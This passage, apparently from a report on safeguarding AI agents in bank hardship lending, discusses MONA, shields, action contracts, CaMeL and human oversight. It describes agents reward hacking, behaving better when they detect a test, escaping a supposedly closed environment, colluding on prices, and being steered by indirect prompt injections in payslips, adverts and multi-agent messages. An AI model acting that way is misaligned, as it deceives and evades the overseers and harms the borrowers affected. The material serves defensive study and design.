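An agent trained with MONA almost always earns less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Some of that loss is desirable, such as the points above 0.4 in the loan task, but some is not. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer who could not see its point would not have approved it. A hardship agent trained with MONA might never discover an unusual combination of loan changes that would keep more people in their homes.

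How much ability is lost depends on the overseer's foresight. If the overseer's forecasts and the optimisation are both perfect, MONA finds the best policy. If the overseer correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent scores at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore improve on skilled staff, but the further a good strategy lies beyond what the overseer can evaluate, the less likely the agent is to learn it.

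In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the AI systems of that time, whose failures they considered detectable and limited in harm. They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and do not trust their monitors to catch them all. Lending decisions that may depend on a protected characteristic fit that exception well.

### Limiting the horizon instead of the actions

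MONA limits how far ahead rewards count in training, but it doesn't restrict the agent's actions, so an agent trained this way could still take 200 steps without supervision and use every tool the bank has. The shorter training horizon weakens the agent's reason to set up a later reward. An autonomy limit or a narrower action scope leaves the training horizon unchanged but reduces the agent's opportunity to set up such a reward.

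Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon usually improved performance when the overseer's forecasts were poor, but it also made cheating more common. A longer horizon remained safe when blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers would therefore want a horizon shorter than the shortest way of cheating, but in real work nobody knows that length in advance.

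The size of a step matters as well. MONA does not prevent misconduct within a single step, so neither it nor a step count would constrain a tool that resolves a whole hardship case in one call. Farquhar and colleagues also note that, even with a short horizon, an agent may stumble on a multi-step reward hack whose first step happens to look good, or bring bad habits from other training.

### The argument of Cohen and colleagues

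Some researchers conclude that sufficiently capable agents of this kind should not exist at all. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a peer-reviewed article in *Science*, are concerned with AI systems that nobody can safely test. They call the systems in question long-term planning agents, a class that includes agents trained by reinforcement learning but is not limited to them. Their argument has four parts:

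1. An agent that pursues reward over a long period has reason to secure that reward. If people can withhold it, a sufficiently capable agent does better by removing their control than by depending on their approval.
2. Such an agent also has reason to behave well when tested, because people would correct it or shut it down if it did not.
3. Good behaviour in a test is therefore poor evidence that the agent is safe.
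4. Since testing cannot establish safety and failure could be catastrophic, regulators should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

Cohen and colleagues also want strict controls on the resources needed to build such agents. Osogami, who proposes an autonomy limit in response to the same worry, points out that their only specific criterion for identifying these agents is training computation.

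A short calculation shows how much depends on the second part. Let $d$ be the probability, before testing, that an agent is dangerous, and $q$ the probability that a dangerous agent passes. If safe agents always pass, then

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{dq}{dq + (1-d)}$$

If the probability that an agent is dangerous starts at $d = 10\%$, passing a test that dangerous agents pass only 20% of the time lowers it to about 2%. If dangerous agents pass 95% of the time, it falls only to about 9.5%. Repeating the test doesn't help if the agent recognises it every time.

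### Objections and replies

The first part describes an ideal planner, but today's agents are language models trained on episodes that end. Reinforcement learning makes actions that earned reward more likely, but it doesn't necessarily produce a model whose goal is reward. An episode that ends after 30 turns also gives no credit for reward that an action would bring next year. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers had evaluated methods for assigning credit on runs of 5 to 30 turns, while coding agents in use routinely take 50 to 100 turns or more.

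The objection is strong when the argument is applied to a current hardship agent, but weaker when the argument is used as a forecast, because episodes are getting longer. KLong's runs averaged hundreds of turns. Habits learned in short episodes can also spread to other tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes an attempt to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that discovered reward hacks in coding tasks later misbehaved in unrelated tests. An agent can therefore acquire harmful tendencies without planning far ahead or pursuing reward for its own sake.

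The incentive also matters only if the agent has a chance to act on it, a condition that Cohen and colleagues include. An agent that can only read accounts and draft letters has few ways to escape human control. This favours restricting what agents can do over banning them, at least while the restrictions hold. But the Hugging Face incident shows that a capable agent may find a way out of an environment its developer believed was closed.

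Much of the evidence on reward hacking comes from tests in which agents cheated flagrantly, so testing catches some misconduct. But more recent results suggest that some agents behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment built to tempt them into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

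This was a few days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added sentence may simply have worked as a reminder to behave, with no concealment involved. Under either explanation, a bank's agent may behave better in an announced test than in ordinary work.

Besides testing an agent's behaviour, a regulator could examine how the developer trained it, study the model's internal workings, or monitor it secretly in real use. Tests might also show that the agent lacks the ability to do serious harm, whatever its aims. These are good reasons to doubt that safety is impossible to establish, but each has limits. An agent might hide its abilities as well as its intentions, and secret monitoring comes too late if one failure would be catastrophic. The third part of the argument therefore holds for behavioural tests but is unproven for evidence as a whole.

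Banning agents that nobody can show to be safe has drawbacks, and there are other ways to reduce the danger. One is MONA, which aims to produce capable agents without rewarding plans that no overseer understands. Cohen and colleagues' argument is most persuasive where a single failure could be irreversible for everyone. An agent at a bank could cause severe but limited harms, and the bank can reduce many of them by restricting what the agent can access. Cohen and colleagues' point about testing still applies to the bank, because a good test record cannot justify removing those restrictions if the agent could tell that it was being tested.

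### What a buyer can do

A bank or hospital usually buys its model and cannot see the rewards used to train it. Even the specialists who tried to reproduce the Anthropic experiment did not know the company's training environments or the details of its later training stages, and they had no access to Claude's weights.

A buyer can still ask the developer about the agent's training. How long were the training episodes? Did the rewards for individual steps depend on later results? Could the agent earn reward by handing a case to a person? What reward hacks did the developer find, and how often do they still occur? The answers would help the buyer decide where to look for problems, but the buyer can rarely verify them, so they should not be the only reason for giving the agent access to payments or prescriptions.

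Some tests need no knowledge of how the agent was trained. The bank can copy Farquhar and colleagues' comparison by submitting pairs of hardship cases that differ only in nationality, age or another protected characteristic. It can mix these pairs into ordinary work without labelling them as tests. A hospital could do the same with patient records, using a copy of the system so that no invented patient affects real care. This method finds bias only in the characteristics somebody thought to vary. It would also miss the eleven-document letter if the agent sent it to everyone. To catch that, the bank would have to ask borrowers whose cases closed as withdrawn why they stopped replying.

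If the bank trains the model further on its own cases, the bank itself chooses the rewards. Closure times, complaint counts and recovered arrears are easy to collect, but an agent could improve all of them by discouraging borrowers. The bank could instead have experienced officers rate individual steps without knowing how the case ended. This would cost more but would avoid rewarding a letter for making people give up. The bank should also keep its monitor's alerts out of the reward. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to continue the same conduct undetected. The bank could then no longer rely on the monitor to detect that conduct.

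## What restricting actions can and cannot guarantee

Even if a bank cannot check how a developer trained its agent, it can guarantee some things about the agent's conduct, provided the guarantee does not depend on the training. A guarantee is a claim that a property holds on every run under stated assumptions. It requires a precise definition of the property, a model of the agent's environment, and a mechanism that enforces the property.

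For the hardship agent, the property might be that refunds never exceed 5,000 dollars a day. The model of the environment would include the assumption that the agent can move money only through the refund tool. The mechanism would be software that adds up the day's refunds and blocks any that would take the total over the limit. If the agent finds another route to the payment system, the bank can lose more than 5,000 dollars in a day even if this software works perfectly.

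### Why a limit on the average is not a guarantee

Researchers often describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and rewards. A constrained decision process adds a cost $c_t$ to each step. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a bound $b$:

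$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le b$$

Suppose the cost is the amount refunded, $\gamma = 1$ and the bound is an average of 200 dollars per case. An agent that refunds 20,000 dollars in one case and nothing in the next 99 satisfies the constraint. The bank could instead set the cost at 1 for any case with an excessive refund and 0 for every other case. A bound of 0.01 would still permit about 100 such cases in 10,000. A bound of zero would permit none, but a trained agent usually meets a bound only approximately, and only on cases like those it was trained on.

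Limits on averages suit aims such as keeping the bank's yearly spending on refunds within a budget, but not duties the bank owes to each borrower separately.

### How a shield works

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a stricter mechanism called a shield, a program that blocks any action that would leave no guaranteed way to keep the system safe. The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, while up to 1 litre a second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

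A tank with 95 litres in it is safe. But if the valve opens at that level, up to 6 litres could flow in before it can close again. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, well before anything has gone wrong. Its designer constructs it as follows:

1. Write the safety rule as a set of permitted and forbidden states.
2. Describe what the environment might do. The description can be crude, but it must not leave out anything that could really happen.
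3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment may make the worst possible moves.
4. Find the winning region $W$, the set of states from which the system can avoid the forbidden states forever.
5. In each state, allow only the actions that lead to another state in $W$.

If $g$ is the current state of the game, $\ell$ the latest observation and $\delta$ the function that gives the next state, the permitted actions are

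$$\{a : \delta(g, \ell, a) \in W\}$$

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, or it can replace an unsafe action with a safe one after the agent chooses. Replacement also works with an agent whose training has finished, so a bank could use it with a model it bought. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield always leaves at least one action available and blocks an action only if, according to the description of the environment, a violation could follow. The guarantee no longer holds if the description is wrong, for example if a faulty valve lets in 5 litres a second.

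The shield has to stay in place after training. If it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one and the agent receives the reward for the safe one, the agent has no reason to stop choosing the unsafe action. Alshiekh and colleagues note that even an agent penalised for unsafe choices may keep some of them in its final policy. A long record without violations does not justify removing the shield, because the shield may have prevented them.

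### A shield for refunds

Suppose the bank allows the hardship agent to refund at most 200 dollars a case and 5,000 dollars a day. Let $C$ be the amount already refunded in the case and $D$ the day's total so far. The shield allows a refund of $x$ dollars only if

$$x > 0, \qquad C + x \le 200, \qquad D + x \le 5{,}000$$

| Refunded in this case | Refunded today | Requested refund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
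| 0 | 1,200 | 150 | Allowed |
| 150 | 1,350 | 60 | Blocked, since the case total would reach 210 |
| 0 | 4,900 | 150 | Blocked, since the day's total would reach 5,050 |
| 0 | 4,900 | 100 | Allowed, but no more refunds today |

A simple proof shows that the daily limit holds. The total starts at zero. If it is at most 5,000 before a request, the shield either blocks the request, which leaves the total unchanged, or allows it because the new total is also at most 5,000. The total therefore never exceeds 5,000, however many requests the agent makes. The proof does not depend on the agent's policy, so it also applies to an agent that learned to cheat in training or one that an attacker controls.

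The proof depends on details that are easy to overlook. Without the condition $x > 0$, a "refund" of −4,000 dollars would charge a borrower, lower the day's total and allow another 4,000 dollars of payments. The software must also check and update the total in one operation, or two copies of the agent could both read a total of 4,900 dollars and each refund 100. If the agent can open a second case for the same borrower, the 200-dollar limit must apply to the borrower as well as to the case.

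In this simple form, the shield doesn't have to look ahead, because refusing a refund never breaks either limit. It does have to look ahead if the agent can promise refunds by letter and the bank must pay them the same day. Once the day's total has reached $4,900, a letter promising another $150 forces the bank to break either its promise or its limit. An ordinary cap would let the letter go out and then block the payment, whereas a shield would count promised refunds towards the total and stop the letter. The shield can do this only if the agent enters the amount in a field that software can read, not just in the text of the letter.

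A shield can enforce a deadline in a similar way. Suppose the bank must answer within 21 days and its officers always need three days to review a case. The shield could transfer any unanswered case to an officer by day 18. A shield could not enforce a duty to answer "eventually" this way, because at no point would the bank have definitely broken it.

A correctly enforced limit can still block the right action. After 25 borrowers have received 200 dollars each, the 26th has to wait until the next day, even if the bank clearly owes the money.

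### Typed action contracts

An enforcement layer for a language-model agent can be simpler than a full shield and check each proposed action separately. This is possible because ordinary software can read each tool call before anything happens. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, built such a layer for a business application that manages clients, tasks and invoices. They describe each action in a typed contract, which specifies the fields the model must fill in, who may use the action, how the software validates it and what code carries it out. The process is as follows:

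1. The software shows the model only the actions that the current user may take. If a permission check fails to run, the software leaves that action out.
2. The model proposes an action and fills in its fields.
3. The software checks the permission again, looks for missing fields and applies the same validation rules that the application uses for its human users.
4. If a name matches several clients, the software returns the list so that the user can choose.
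5. Sensitive tasks, and tasks with several actions, wait for the user's approval.
6. The application carries out the action through its usual services, so the model never has direct access to the database.

A refund contract for the hardship agent could require a case number, a fee and an amount. The bank's own system would confirm that the fee appears on that borrower's account and that the refund is no larger than the fee. It would then apply the case and daily limits.

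### Do contracts make an agent more useful?

Sohail and Haider tested their system on 25 scenarios, once with every protection on and once with three of them off. The second version showed the model every action, skipped validation and approved everything automatically.

| Measure | Protections on | Three protections off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes to records | 0 | 2 |
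| Tasks in which a person stepped in | 8 | 0 |
| Time per routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

In one of the two unsafe changes, the agent added a note to the wrong client's record. In the other, it entered incorrect data for a client it had misidentified. The user had permission to make both changes and the requests were in the correct format, so the application's own checks did not stop them.

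Sohail and Haider conclude that the protections made the system more useful as well as safer. In one example that supports this, a user asked for a new client record without giving an email address or phone number. The protected version listed the missing fields for the model, which then asked the user for them. The other version returned only a general error, and the model guessed values until its third attempt succeeded.

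The comparison is not entirely fair, because people helped only the protected version. When three clients were called John, the user of that version chose the right one. In the version without approval, the model sent all the actions of a multi-step task in rapid succession, and every such task failed. It might have succeeded without approval if it had waited for each action to finish. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of limits from that of human help, clearer error messages and better timing. But it may also understate the value of limits, because the application's own permission checks stayed on in both versions and stopped several forbidden requests.

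The experiment was also small. Each version attempted each scenario once, using GPT-4o-mini, which Sohail and Haider deliberately chose as a less capable model. A stronger model might have asked which John the user meant. The scenarios also included an unusually large share of difficult cases. The success rates for each type imply that five of the six extra completed tasks involved ambiguous names or several actions. The paper is inconsistent about the sixth, a routine task. In one table the less protected version failed it, but in the text both versions have a perfect score on routine work.

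With no unsafe changes in 25 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. The small number of trials matters less for permissions, because code removes forbidden actions from the list whatever the model does. But the check for ambiguous names depended partly on the model and worked in only three of four cases, so the protection was weakest against the kind of error that caused both unsafe changes.

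In another test, *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that limiting Claude Sonnet 4.6's actions with an enforcement layer reduced its performance by 8.6 percentage points on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, even with simulated human approval for some blocked actions.

### CaMeL: separating the plan from untrusted data

The hardship agent reads documents that the bank did not write, such as payslips, and one of them could contain hidden instructions to refund every fee to an outside account. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. A refund limit would cap the loss, but the agent would still be following the attacker's instructions.

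CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents such text from adding actions to the agent's plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design. In a hardship case, it would work like this:

1. A planning model reads the bank's instruction and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the borrower's documents. It writes a short program that extracts the income from the payslip, compares it with expenses and enters a pending repayment schedule.
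2. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the payslip and returns the income.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records which values came from the payslip.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter can apply security policies, such as a ban on sending money to an account number taken from a document.

The hidden text might cause the second model to return the wrong income. It cannot add a refund, because the program doesn't contain one.

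This guarantee limits which actions the agent can take, but doesn't ensure that the information behind them is true. If the program defers payments when income is low and asks an officer to consider refusal when it is high, a forged payslip can still determine which it does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. In the paper's demonstration, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The agent's plan included closing cookie notices, so it clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's website.

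### What CaMeL costs

Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, though how many fewer depends on the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks in which a coordinating agent hands work to four specialists. Running CaMeL in every agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Other comparisons show larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's published code to AgentDojo, where CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and the paper's own system completed 59. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. A few attacks on SecureClaw did, but unlike CaMeL, it let the agent react to each result as it worked. The adaptation may account for some of CaMeL's losses. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL needs a description of what each tool returns, because the planning model must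 write its program before seeing any output.

Planning in advance is also the main conflict with long-horizon training, which teaches an agent to choose each step after seeing the result of the last. CaMeL's planner must anticipate every result that matters. If payslips contradict the bank statements and the planner's program has no branch for that, the agent cannot add one during the case. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, and attributes it to CaMeL's inability to handle tasks that develop beyond the first instruction.

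A planner can partly compensate by writing much longer programs. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of alternatives that a given run never used. The resulting agents retained up to 57% of the performance of unprotected leading models. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that a later design, COBRA, completed 36 of 86 matched tasks, compared with 22 for Foerster and colleagues' version. The performance loss is therefore shrinking, but a bank that uses such a design today still gives up a substantial part of the agent's ability.

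Whether that sacrifice is necessary depends partly on the model. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues with 949 attacks per model, attackers succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn against concluding from this that a strong model needs no further protection, because the test used a fixed set of attacks, and people who adapted their attacks to the model have had some success against every leading model tested. The zero was measured only on the attacks in the test, and a determined attacker will look for others.

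### Guarantees that fail when agents work together

A bank's system of agents can be unsafe even if each agent has its own guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, had it summarised, and told a third agent to send the summary to a colleague named Julie. The database also contained a malicious instruction, which the first two agents treated as data. But the coordinator included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

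They also prove that if agents can pass on what their tools return, as most useful agents can, any system with at least two agents and one untrusted source of data lacks CaMeL's guarantee, even if each agent has it individually. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output. In their tests, no attacks succeeded against multi-CaMeL, while 0.2% succeeded when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced task success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

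This repair works because one organisation controls all the agents. The bank could not require a debt charity's agent to use the same two channels, so the repair does not prevent the failures between organisations that Reid and colleagues warn about.

### Permitted actions that add up to harm

Actions that are acceptable individually can also do harm in combination, as Osogami warned. If a bank limits each refund to 200 dollars but sets no limit on the total, an agent can pay out 200,000 dollars in a thousand refunds. A cumulative limit solves this problem because the harm increases with the total refunded, which the bank already records. Securities brokers similarly limit a client's total exposure as well as the size of each order.

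Other harms are less suitable for a running total:

| Harm | Would a cumulative limit prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Many small refunds that add up to a large sum | Yes, with a limit on the total |
| Repeated refunds to one borrower through new cases | Yes, if the bank counts by borrower |
| Reading thousands of accounts without a reason | Mostly, with a daily limit on the number of accounts |
| Entering a new schedule and then confirming it | No, but a rule can require someone else to confirm it |
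| Asking borrowers for so many documents that they give up | Only if someone thinks to limit the number of documents |
| Refusing self-employed borrowers too often | No, because the bank must compare groups of similar cases |
| Keeping prices high alongside a competitor's agent | No |

Even a cumulative limit that works caps losses only within its period. An agent that stays just below a limit of 5,000 dollars a day could pay out more than 1.8 million dollars in a year. Adding weekly and yearly limits would reduce the possible loss from an error that accumulates slowly, and so would limiting payments to any one account.

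Limits that one firm sets are least effective when several firms cause the harm together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competing firms whose pricing programs learned by a simple form of reinforcement learning. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs enough to make the first cut unprofitable, and prices then gradually rose again.

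Suppose two banks use AI agents to set interest rates on loans. The agents could keep rates above the competitive level while staying within the range that each bank's managers approved, and without sending a forbidden message. A limit on the number of rate changes would not help, since keeping a rate high takes few changes. A maximum rate would limit the harm, but a regulator would need a good estimate of the competitive rate to set it well.

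### Permitted actions that are wrong for the customer

A single action can also satisfy every rule and still be a mistake. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of a refund below the authorised limit. The permission system can confirm the amount, but it cannot determine whether the case needs a manager or the customer's consent. They express this kind of failure as

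$$\text{Valid}(a) \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin I$$

where $a$ is the action and $I$ is the set of actions that the owner of the agent would actually want.

AgentBound adds two checks to the permission system. One uses the owner's rules, such as when the agent must ask for approval. The other uses a description of what the action does and whether anyone can undo it. The strictest result applies, so permission for an action never overrides a rule against it. This makes $\text{Valid}$ a better approximation of $I$, but only where someone has anticipated the problem and written a rule for it.

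In a hardship case, software can check that payslips are on file before the agent drafts a refusal. It can also recalculate the borrower's disposable income from the bank's records. It cannot determine whether a borrower who has just lost a second job would be better off with a three-month deferral or a longer loan. Both are permitted, and the better choice may depend on the borrower's chances of finding work.

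The bank can still make the agent's likely mistakes less harmful by letting only officers issue refusals. If the agent then judges a case poorly, it may cost the bank money or leave a borrower with an unsuitable deferral, but it cannot wrongly refuse anyone on its own.

### Proving that the enforcement layer works

All these guarantees hold only if the enforcement software has no relevant errors. Testing can miss a fault that appears only under an unusual sequence of requests. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers.

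Such proofs used to require years of expert work, but AI has made them much easier to obtain. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that these programs finish without crashes or memory errors on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, within a model of a particular type of processor and operating system.

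*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs too long for anyone to read in full. Nobody has to read them, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, even if the model that wrote it makes things up, as Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*. A bank could therefore use a proof written by an AI model that it would not trust to issue a refund.

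Anthropic's project did not verify a bank's enforcement layer, and proving that software will not crash is different from proving that it limits refunds. But the refund shield is far smaller than most software libraries, and its main property fits in one line. Many more firms should now be able to afford to verify such a layer. The proof would also remain valid if the bank switched to a more capable model, because it covers the layer and makes no assumptions about the agent. The bank could use a model with more long-horizon training without weakening its refund limits, provided the new model still had no other route to the payment system.

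A valid proof can still be about the wrong property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a software verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now choosing the right specification and assumptions. Keles (2026) also warns, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, that formally verified systems can have bugs. If the bank's specification omits the fact that staff can also issue refunds, a verified limit on the agent will not keep the bank's total refunds below 5,000 dollars.

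Making proofs easier to produce does much less to show that the agent's judgement is sound, because someone would first have to define the right help in terms a computer can check. That is possible for an affordability calculation, but rarely for a choice between two reasonable forms of help.

Proving that software follows a formula does not show that the formula is correct. In the case of the wrongful refusals at Wells Fargo, trying to prove that the software followed its formula would have exposed any mistake in implementing it. But if the formula itself overestimated attorneys' fees, the proof could have succeeded while the software applied the same mistake to every homeowner.

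## Human approval before an action and audit afterwards

An enforcement layer cannot judge which kind of help suits a borrower, so a bank may want a person to do so. An officer can make that judgement before the agent acts, or an auditor can examine the case afterwards. Both depend on how much people can read and how carefully.

### Four forms of human oversight

"Human oversight" can mean several arrangements, which make very different demands on staff:

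| Form | What the person does | In a hardship case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Accepts or rejects an action before it happens | An officer signs every refusal | The officer may sign without reading |
| Intervention by exception | Watches the work and steps in when something looks wrong | An officer takes over a case in which the agent has asked for the same payslip twice | An action may take effect before anyone notices |
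| Bounds set in advance | Decides once what the agent may do | A manager caps refunds at 200 dollars a case | Nobody foresees every case |
| Power to halt | Stops the agent altogether | The head of the team suspends the agent after a run of wrong letters | Borrowers still need answers |

Human approval suits actions that nobody can undo. A person who steps in only when something looks wrong needs a delay between the agent's decision and its effect, and agents work fast. Anthropic reports that its coding agent, Claude Code, works for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. A bank can create the delay by holding every letter in an outbox for four hours, during which an officer can withdraw it.

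Bounds on an agent's actions take the least human attention, because a manager who spends two days writing a refund rule covers every refund that year. They are also the only form of oversight that works when nobody is on duty.

The power to halt an agent depends in practice on whether staff or another system can take over its work. Suppose a large bank's agent handles 1,000 new cases a day, and an officer working alone needs an hour for each. If the bank stops the agent and has kept only 20 officers, each working seven hours a day, they can handle 140 cases a day. The backlog then grows by 860 cases a day while statutory deadlines keep running. The head of the team will therefore hesitate to stop the agent, even with good evidence that it is making mistakes. To make stopping it practical, the bank has to pay for spare staff or have a simpler system to fall back on.

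### How much time review takes

Suppose each of the 1,000 daily cases takes the agent 40 steps and an officer needs 30 seconds to check a step. Checking everything takes

$$1{,}000 \times 40 \times 30 \text{ seconds} = 1{,}200{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 333 \text{ hours}$$

a day, or the full time of about 48 officers. If approval triggers pick out 2% of the steps, officers check 800 of them and need under seven hours, which one person could manage.

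The saving is real, but the 30 seconds may be too little for the steps that matter. An officer can check in half a minute that the agent opened the right account. Deciding whether a refusal is justified means reading the payslips. Here are some alternatives, with times chosen for illustration:

| What people check | Items a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 40,000 | 30 seconds | 333 |
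| The 2% of steps that set off a trigger | 800 | 30 seconds | 7 |
| The same 2%, with the documents | 800 | 10 minutes | 133 |
| Every refusal, if a tenth of cases end in one | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 |
| A random sample of finished cases | 50 | 20 minutes | 17 |

Step-by-step approval also slows each case down. If an officer takes ten minutes on average to respond to a request, 40 requests add 6 hours and 40 minutes of waiting, even though the officer spends only 20 minutes checking them.

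A trigger's usefulness depends on which steps it selects. At the 99.5% accuracy per step assumed earlier, the agent makes about 200 wrong steps a day. A trigger that chose 2% of steps at random would select about four of them. A trigger that fires on irreversible actions may not select many more, but it stops the agent where an error would do lasting damage. The officer must then be able to trace an error to its cause. If the agent misread a payslip at step 5 and drafts a refusal at step 38, the draft will look consistent with everything the agent wrote in between.

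Audit afterwards takes less time because the auditor can check a sample. If a fault affects 1% of cases and an auditor reads 50 random cases a day, recognising the fault whenever it appears, the chance of finding at least one example is 39% on the first day and 92% by the end of the fifth. By then, about 50 borrowers will have received a wrong decision. Sampling could have exposed the error behind Wells Fargo's refusals within weeks instead of years, but only if the auditors had recalculated the attorneys' fees independently. It would not have prevented the first refusals, and it is unlikely to catch a mistake that happens only once.

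### Whether people really check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An officer with this bias may accept a wrong recommendation that the documents contradict, or may miss a problem because the agent did not flag it. The work encourages this habit. If one step in 200 is wrong, an officer who approves everything without reading is right 99.5% of the time and may wait months to hear of a mistake.

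The best large-scale data on how people supervise agents come from software. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users.

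Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since a person who has approved every action in advance has less reason to interrupt. But Claude Code requires approval for every action by default, so some users may simply have changed a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Whatever the cause, the interruption rate doesn't measure how many of the other 91% of turns contained an error that users missed.

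The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Much of the oversight therefore consisted of giving the agent information it lacked. An officer who remembers that a local factory closed last month could likewise help a hardship agent, but only by looking at the case while it is still open.

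On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A bank needs the opposite pattern, because a complicated hardship case needs an officer more than a simple one does.

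From these findings Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer rules that ask whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells these agents, and its evidence covers how people behave, not how much harm they prevented. Inside the company, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 a session, but the models and the users also changed in that period. Anthropic acknowledges that software suits this kind of supervision because programmers can test code before releasing it, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. The argument is convincing against requiring approval of all 40 steps, but weak against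 requiring approval of a refusal letter, because intervening after the borrower has read it is too late.

A bank can measure its officers' automation bias with a controlled test in which one group decides a set of cases without recommendations and another decides the same cases with deliberately wrong ones. If 10% of the first group's decisions are wrong and 60% of the second group's are, the bad recommendations raised the error rate by 50 percentage points. The bank can also mix flawed proposals into officers' ordinary approval work and use software to stop them from taking effect if approved. If officers catch 20 of 50, their measured detection rate is 40%, though with so few proposals the true rate could be from about 28% to 54%.

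### What a reviewer needs

Officers need enough time to review well, and the bank can check from its own records whether they have it. If an officer approves 100 refusals in a seven-hour day, each gets about four minutes. An approval given nine seconds after the officer opens a 20-page file is evidence that the officer did not read it.

Authority means that the officer can change the result. The EU's AI Act requires firms that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted from artificialintelligenceact.eu). An officer who needs a manager's consent to overrule the agent, but not to agree with it, lacks full authority. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the professional association IAPP warns that firms tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It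 suggests looking instead for a named reviewer, that person's power to decide, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

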